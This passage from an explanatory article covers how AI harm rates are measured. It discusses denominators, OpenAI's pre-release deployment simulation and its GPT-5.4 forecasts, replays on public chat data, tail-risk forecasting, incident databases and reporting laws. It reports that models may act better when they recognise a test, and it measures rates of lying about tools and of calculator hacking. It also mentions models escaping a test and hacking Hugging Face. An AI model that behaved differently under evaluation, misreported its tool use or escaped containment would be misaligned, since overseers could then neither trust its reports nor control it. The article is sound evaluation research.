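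A company-wide rate could improve over the same months because Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's analysis labels each one as a distinct task. For example, Claude.ai might have 10,000 conversations, with 4,000 harmless ones about code and 100 harmful ones about other things. If half of the coding conversations move to Claude Code and each becomes 20 harmless calls, the company-wide rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%, even though there are still 100 harmful conversations.

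| Denominator | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 100 of 8,000 (1.25%) |
| Claude.ai conversations and API calls | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 100 of 48,000 (0.21%) |

One rate rose by a quarter and the other fell by almost four fifths, even though the same people did the same things and had the same 100 harmful conversations.

Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would give coding still more weight. In work-related conversations on Claude, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many, according to Anthropic. One app therefore counts as much as at least 15 explanations. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) used this unit to study 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies'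 models. In its role-play category, 58% of tokens come from role-playing games. Token shares like these can't be used as shares of conversations when calculating a harm rate.

Most published figures on the mix of use leave out part of the traffic. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers personal ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026 but excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. The disempowerment study's sample also contains only consumer conversations, from Claude.ai. The missing part is large, since people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

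Including all this coding would almost certainly lower the average rate of disempowerment potential. But the API is also used for customer service and other work for the public. The December rates don't cover conversations in any companion app that an outside company runs on Claude, and those may be as personal as any on Claude.ai.

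## Experiments that hold the traffic or the model fixed

While the rate in Claude conversations that users rated was rising, Anthropic released new models and the mix of subjects shifted, so the data can't show how much each contributed. An experiment can hold the conversations fixed by having two models answer the same ones, or hold the model fixed by having it answer two sets of conversations. Apart from chance, any difference in rates must then come from the models in the first case and from the conversations in the second.

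### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced deployment simulation, an experiment of the first kind. Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. Researchers randomly sample user turns from recent conversations with the model now in service. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
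2. The unreleased model writes its own reply to that message, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions labels the replies for each known category. The share it flags is the forecast of the rate after release.
5. If the company releases the model, researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

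The prefix is the part of the conversation that the researchers keep. If someone has spent six turns on a tax form with the old model, the new model receives all six, including the old model's answers, and writes only the next reply.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started using the method in its pre-release safety review. One advantage over conventional tests is that the simulated conversations don't look like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from every group of conventional tests.

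When the old and new models answer the same prefixes, each stratum has the same share for both, so there can be no mix effect. Replay rules out mix effects for every possible division of the traffic, including by age, mood or anything else that nobody recorded, whereas standardisation does so only for the strata an analyst has chosen.

Forecasting the new model's rate in actual use is harder. The forecast applies the new model's rates to the old traffic, Σ wₖr′ₖ, while the rate after release depends on the new traffic, Σ w′ₖr′ₖ. The difference, Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)r′ₖ, is a mix effect. For the invented company with two products, a replay of quarter 1's conversations would have forecast 19.4 harms per 100,000, nearly three times the quarter 2 rate of 6.9, even though it used the new model's correct rate for each product.

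### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The experiments cover four models in the GPT-5 series, all of them "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The team used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, dated 12 to 26 March 2026. It made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but publicly registered those for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

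The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 turns. The error is the larger of the two rates, forecast or actual, divided by the smaller.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
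| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, almost exactly as the replay predicted. The replay also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but that rate tripled too.

Across three releases and 20 categories, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so simply repeating the previous model's rates would also give a high correlation. The team's main registered hypothesis was that replay would beat that method, but the data did not support it. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

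Replay did better where rates had changed, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. But a company can't know before a release which categories those will be.

In the second comparison, the team tested replay against forecasts from OpenAI's sets of hard cases, based on how results on those sets had related to live rates in the past. Replay did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team corrected a mistake in the hard-case forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't count this result as confirmation. Replay had a larger lead in predicting direction. In the 13 instances where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times and the hard-case forecasts seven times.

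The team also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's turns, and the audit after release found none. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times or more. Even if that is true, a behaviour found in 0.003% of 2.5 billion daily messages would occur more than 70,000 times a day.

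### How much of the error came from the traffic

The team then replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If the result differs from GPT-5.4's live rate, the difference must come from the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. If it differs from the replay on GPT-5.2's conversations, the difference must come from the prefixes.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. A perfect environment would have reduced the worst error from 21× to about 2.5×. The team suspects the main cause was a technical difference between the simulation and the live service, which it has since fixed.

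An error of 2.5× is still large for an effect unrelated to the new model. The change in conversations from one release to the next could by itself multiply or divide a category's rate by about 2.5. Users may not account for all of this change, since the prefixes also contain earlier replies from two different models.

Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in service. For the median category, this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next, though it was smaller for the categories that changed most between models. OpenAI sometimes changes ChatGPT's standing instructions between releases, so traffic may not be the only cause. But a company that compared one week before a release with one week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

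### What replay leaves out

A replay can only include what people asked before the release. A replay of GPT-5.1's conversations predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less sexual content than its predecessor, with 37.8 cases per 100,000 turns compared with 56.2. The actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.2 as the baseline for GPT-5.4, apparently on newer conversations, the simulated rate was 100.3. The most likely explanation is that the conversations had changed, although the simulation may have changed too. They now think that sampling only the most recent traffic might have worked better. They also warn that the forecasts may not stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do, because people find new uses for new abilities.

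Users who did not let OpenAI use their data are also missing, and the check after release can't reveal the resulting error because it leaves out the same people. If these users sent half of all messages and received bad replies at twice the rate of everyone else, the forecast and the check would agree perfectly, but the true overall rate would be 50% higher than both.

Harms that build up over many turns are the hardest to measure by replaying old conversations, because the user was responding to the old model. If the new model is more flattering, some users will stay longer and confide more, but replaying one reply can't show that. In early experiments, the team simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. That result is only weakly reassuring, because the team's graders label only the final reply and would miss a harm spread over twenty turns. The forecast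 for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, which is consistent with such effects but could also be explained by changed traffic or a faulty environment.

Replaying an agent's work can be dangerous because an agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests. An unreleased model doing this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so the team had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The coding-task rates in the GPT-6 Astra system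 card came from a similar replay.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. OpenAI's companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), tested whether conversations this old could still predict current rates. Sheahan and Carroll had five models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then graded the replies for 19 categories of misbehaviour and compared the results with OpenAI's production rates.

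The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the actual rate was usually between about 1 and 110. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check a company's claim that a rate has halved. For the three models in the main paper, the average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent ChatGPT conversations.

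Old public traffic worked best for ordinary chatbot failures, such as forbidden content, but it could also reveal a quirk of a particular model. GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, did so at similar rates on WildChat and in live traffic, although the WildChat conversations were more than a year older than the model. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. In the main paper, WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower live rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

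It did worst in six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for a group of eight categories that includes these six. No error can be below 1×, so the six could average no more than 5× or 6× on that measure. The 37 must come from a different calculation, which they don't explain, but the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score. It did worst in these categories because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user turns, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

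A public set of conversations also allows comparisons between companies. Differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's live rates reflect their traffic as well as their models, and neither company can replay the other's logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Anthropic researchers had also scored 11 of these models with Petri, their automated auditing tool, and their ranking of the 11 was almost identical to the WildChat ranking (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Even a fair ranking on shared prompts doesn't give any model's live rate, because each company's users ask for different things.

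### One model with two groups of users

Kireyev's study of refusals includes an example of the opposite design, with the model fixed and the traffic varied. Kireyev uses the randomness in a model's answers to study how often users give up after a chatbot refuses a request. One request in the logs, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin, appears ten times word for word, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and complied once. Across many near-identical prompts, Kireyev compares how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

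Users of the chatbot Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. Models mostly refuse risky prompts, and people who send those prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply, so most of the 21-point gap came from differences between the prompts rather than from the refusals.

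Kireyev analysed one fixed version of GPT-4o on two pools of WildChat conversations. A refusal lowered re-engagement by 7.6 points in general traffic (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.6) and by 2.9 points in a pool enriched with risky prompts (1.5 to 4.4). Since the model was the same, the gap suggests that the effect depends partly on who is asking and for what. But the intervals overlap, and if the two estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

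The names of the pools are also a little misleading. For both pools, the analysis includes only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool gave at least a slight risk score, and the median score was lower in the enriched pool (0.14 against 0.18). The analysis therefore compares two samples of somewhat risky prompts rather than safe prompts with dangerous ones.

Accounting for repeat users can overturn a result of this kind. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the enriched pool, refusals seemed to make people 8.2 points more likely to continue, with an interval of 6.0 to 10.3 if every conversation is treated as independent. Allowing for clustering by user multiplied the standard error by 6.55 and widened the interval to between −5.9 and 22.2, which includes zero. By the design effect, the nearly 30,000 conversations gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

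These figures measure how users react to refusals, not harm. After a refusal in the GPT-3.5 Turbo pool, 78% of users' non-empty messages repeated the refused request or pressed harder for it. Someone who keeps trying to get forbidden instructions counts as re-engaged, so a higher re-engagement rate may be bad for safety. The study is useful here as a warning that a rate measured with one group of users may not hold for another, even with an identical model.

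### From a test sample to deployment volume

Even if the model and the traffic mix both stay the same, the number of queries can grow. Suppose that each query has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic reply:

| Queries | Average rate | Expected catastrophic replies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
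| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 99.995% |

The rate is the same in every row. For a harm that a company must not cause even once, such as giving someone a working recipe for a nerve agent, the last column matters most, and a safety rate doesn't include it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate that column from a small test. The work, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the fact that a query which gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Each query i has an elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n queries is then

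1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test probably doesn't include the worst of them. To estimate how high the probabilities get among more queries, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare each one is. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of queries.

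Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 has at least 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but a set of 100,000 queries would typically include one that gets a harmful answer about one time in ten.

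To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. At the volumes reported for mid-2025, ChatGPT received 90,000 messages about every three seconds, so using the method for a real deployment means extrapolating much further than anyone has checked.

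The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, meaning that the traffic mix is unchanged. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the method can fail even then. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common kinds of prompt. On WildChat prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Their remedy, training models so that the line fits better, worked well in two artificial settings and also helped on the toxic prompts.

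In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. The models were unchanged, so the increase came only from giving them more chances to fail.

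Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a paraphrase raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues still predicted the worst case among unseen queries quite reliably, but they had randomly split paraphrases of the same requests between the test set and the "deployment" set. Real users' queries are unlikely to resemble a test set that closely.

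For the same reason, a tail probability means little without a description of the prompts behind it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, using artificial prompts from a precisely defined distribution. The estimates for a single model varied substantially from one prompt distribution to another. The paper presents its estimates as a controlled way to compare models, not as a measure of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

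A company with its own logs can do better by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues propose for future versions of deployment simulation. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, as in their example, and always among the 0.1% that are at risk, where its rate is therefore one in 10,000. If the company drew half of a sample of a million from at-risk conversations, it would expect about 50 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that half by 0.1% gives the overall rate. This works only if the company can recognise at-risk conversations and knows their share of the traffic. It can't reveal failures that a new feature will make possible, because no old conversation contains them.

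## Incident counts and estimates of exposure

People outside an AI company have no logs to replay or sample. They can count the incidents that reach the news or the courts and estimate how much the systems are used from surveys, web traffic and whatever the companies publish.

Two public databases supply most of the counts. Outside contributors submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined both in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

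A rise in such a count can have three causes:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

The incident count triples if use triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report a case. Someone who saw only the count might conclude that the technology was getting more dangerous.

### How harms get into the databases

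Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reached each of these six filters got through, only one harm in 64 would appear in the database. If people got better at recognising AI as a cause, so that three quarters of cases passed that filter, the count would rise by 50% with no extra harm.

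The filters favour sudden and dramatic events. They will probably let through a chatbot's shocking reply in English that spreads on social media, but exclude a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, even if the model harms far more people.

Databases can also count too much. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may become a second incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. A search for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, gave very different growth rates depending on what was counted:

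| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6× |
| OECD monitor, harms in distinct individual cases | 1 | 4 | 4× |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6× |
| AI Incident Database, estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000× |

The estimate of harm in the last row rose by thousands, and two entries account for nearly all of the increase. One is an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The increase came largely from the other, OpenAI's published figure for how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which measures users' distress rather than harmful replies.

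### The monitoring question and the two estimates

To separate the three causes, Mengesha and colleagues start with a four-part monitoring question: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" In their self-harm question, the subject is US users' conversations with chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support, the risk event is the chatbot failing to discourage self-harm or outright encouraging it, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines the numerator.

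A question can be too narrow to answer from the databases. A question only about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, for example, would have few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a reason to widen the question.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The method ranks the evidence in four tiers:

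1. An authoritative source, such as a register of crash reports, gives the number directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Experts give a plausible range because the data can't support even a rough estimate.
4. The analyst abstains because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

A rate calculated from an incident count and an estimate of exposure is only as certain as the less certain of the two. The number of genuine cases in an incident database is only a lower limit on the true number.

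Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per unit of exposure, and the directions of the two trends determine the class:

| Class | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Measures for the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keep the current strategy |
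| Unclassifiable | At least one trend unknown or too close to call | | Better data |

A harm's class doesn't depend on the absolute count. A harm can be classed as Mitigating while the number of victims grows every year, and a Concentrating harm with many victims may deserve attention before an Escalating one with few.

### The self-harm estimate

No public source gives the number of conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues built a tier 2 estimate. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and divided the result by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of AI services in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied these totals by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent,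 and by the share of replies that fell short in OpenAI's tests.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Harmful share of exposure | 60% | 33% | ×0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per unit of exposure fell to roughly 0.55 of its earlier level, so the class is Mitigating, even though the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7. The correct order is 1.7/3.)

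Mengesha and colleagues also calculate how firmly the estimates support that class. They assume that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, and draw random values within those margins. Mitigating gets a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. With the same margins, the probability that harm per conversation fell is about 84%. The weight for Mitigating is lower than this probability because a final step moves weight to Unclassifiable when the random draws disagree about a trend's direction.

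The margins are rough judgments, and the simulation wrongly treats errors in harm and exposure as independent. The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by a failure rate, so if the analysts overestimated exposure by half, they overestimated harm by half too, and the error cancels when they divide one by the other. If the factor-of-two margin for harm already includes the error in exposure, accounting for this raises the weight of Mitigating to about 80%.

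### How well the estimate holds up

Mengesha and colleagues apply a single estimate, 0.15% for ChatGPT from October 2025, to every week of both years and to every platform, so the threefold rise in exposure reflects only a threefold rise in users. If a larger share of users had sought such support in 2024, the harmful share would still have fallen from 60% to 33%, but the absolute count might have fallen too. With a 2024 prevalence above 0.25%, there would have been more than 4 million harmful conversations that year, and the count would have dropped in 2025.

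The figure also doesn't match the monitoring question well. It counts users, some of whom have several such conversations a week, and it covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the question includes anyone seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Both differences suggest the true exposure was higher.

The failure rates are less reliable. Mengesha and colleagues use about 60% up to July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October. They base these rates on OpenAI's tests of hard cases, which don't represent ordinary traffic, and a reply can fail those tests without encouraging self-harm. If the real failure rates were a tenth as high, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The trend would be the same, but the totals of 2.4 and 4 million can't be used to estimate how many people received a harmful reply.

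The trend depends on whether the tests exaggerate the improvement. The assumed fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5 found a 52% reduction. If the clinicians' figure is used and the number of users grew steadily during 2025, harm per unit of exposure would have fallen to 70–80% of its 2024 level, depending on when the improvement came.

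Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace as OpenAI's. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If the failure rate on all other platforms had stayed at 60%, the average for 2025 would be about 42% instead of 33%, with about 5 million harmful conversations. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users worldwide. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or character platforms separately.

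All these variations still give a falling rate of harm per conversation, so Mitigating is probably the right class. The claim that the number of harmful conversations was growing is less secure, because it holds only for yearly totals. The same inputs give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025, when there were seven times as many users as at the start. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within the period. A quarterly comparison would have detected this one, but it would have relied even more heavily on the test results.

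### Why attacks are hard to classify

Exposure to a chatbot's mistakes grows with use, so user numbers give at least a rough estimate of it. The number of deliberate attacks is harder to estimate because attackers don't publish how many they attempt, and few people report the attempts that fail.

Investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices) are an example. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, which is probably an undercount, and older surveys suggest that fewer than one in 20 fraud victims complain to any official body. Suppose that the actual number of deepfake victims rose by half. The average attempt became 25% less likely to succeed if scammers doubled their attempts, but 25% more likely to succeed if they made only 20% more.

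The useful denominator is the number of people whom scammers approached, which nobody knows. Dividing by the 249 million American adults who use the internet would give a rate that rises and falls almost exactly with the count, because that number barely changes from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues call this case Unclassifiable.

Recorded incidents are also a poor denominator for estimating how often AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial organisations succeed. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Breaches made up about 87% of recorded incidents at the large organisations in the first year and 96% in the second. Attacks are unlikely to have succeeded that often. Large firms probably handled most failed attacks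 themselves, so those attacks never reached Verizon's data. If so, the share of recorded incidents that were breaches reflects reporting habits rather than the strength of defences.

Mengesha and colleagues think even a crude estimate of the attacked population would help. Government authorities may have enough data to make one, since financial organisations disclose breaches to them directly.

### Legal duties to report incidents

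Several laws require companies to report incidents or publish counts, but none of the duties below includes reporting the amount of use, which is needed to turn a count into a rate.

| Duty | What companies report | Denominator needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Decisions made or people assessed, by type of system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Use of the kind that led to the incident, such as medical conversations |
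| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Agents' tasks or running time, with internal use separate |
| California, SB 243 | Referrals to crisis services | Conversations in which users express suicidal thoughts |
| US federal law on child exploitation | Reports to a national tip line | Files scanned and images requested, separately |

Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027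 and August 2028, so few reports are likely before those dates.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, as the law firm network act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Both duties lead to investigations of individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports, so outsiders may not even learn how many there are.

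California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The report has four fields, which CounselStack reproduces: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last field would let the state count internal and external incidents separately, but without figures on use it couldn't calculate a rate for either.

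The public will see little of this information. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the CalMatters summary of the bill. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). CalMatters (2025) reported that this summary will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved.

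The count also depends on the law's narrow definition of an incident. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply. The first yearly summary could leave out one of the most serious incidents of its kind. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. If the state widens the definition, later counts may rise for that reason alone.

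New York and Illinois have also enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Adding up the three states' reports could count a single incident three times.

SB 243, another California law, covers companion chatbots. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service, according to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year, and the state will post the data online. More referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that detection had improved, or just that the service had grown.

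An earlier version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts. Suppose an operator detects 10,000 cases and makes 9,000 referrals one year, then detects 50,000 cases and makes 10,000 referrals the next. Referrals rise by 11%, but the share of detected cases that lead to one falls from 90% to 20%. The final text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, limits the report to the number of referrals and the operator's protocols, so readers could calculate that share only if the operator published its detections elsewhere. Even then, neither count would include the cases that the operator's software missed.

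### Child-safety reports

A count alone can be badly misleading, as the oldest of these reporting systems shows. US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

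About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning data intended for training its models. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had one box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set. Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, and by its own account none of those reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have been abuse material. For months, newspapers and a Senate press release treated the total as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images.

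Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total was between 330,000 and 400,000, where the lower figure is the sum of NCMEC's other categories. That is still five or six times the 2024 figure. About 182,000 of these reports involved people who possessed, made or tried to make such material with AI. A reader would need the number of training files Amazon scanned to interpret its reports, and the number of image requests to interpret the reports of attempts to generate images.

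Changes in the law can also change the count. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows a 323% rise in reports of child sex trafficking after a 2024 law required companies to report it for the first time. The increase can't be read as growth in trafficking. NCMEC regards the new number as a more realistic picture of an existing problem.

OpenAI's own figures are easier to compare with its number of users. The company made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a rise of 69%. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users on average in the first period and more than 900 million by February 2026. That is about 150 reports per million weekly users in the first period and at most about 140 in the second, so growth in users could explain the whole increase.

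The rate per user is still a poor measure of how often people misuse the system. OpenAI may report the same user or file more than once, and *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* points out that reports can also increase when a platform changes its automated moderation or its criteria for reporting. If OpenAI published how many uploaded files it scanned, how many image requests it received and when its detection rules changed, outsiders could distinguish an increase in misuse from an increase in overall use.

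## Denominators in driverless car and hospital safety

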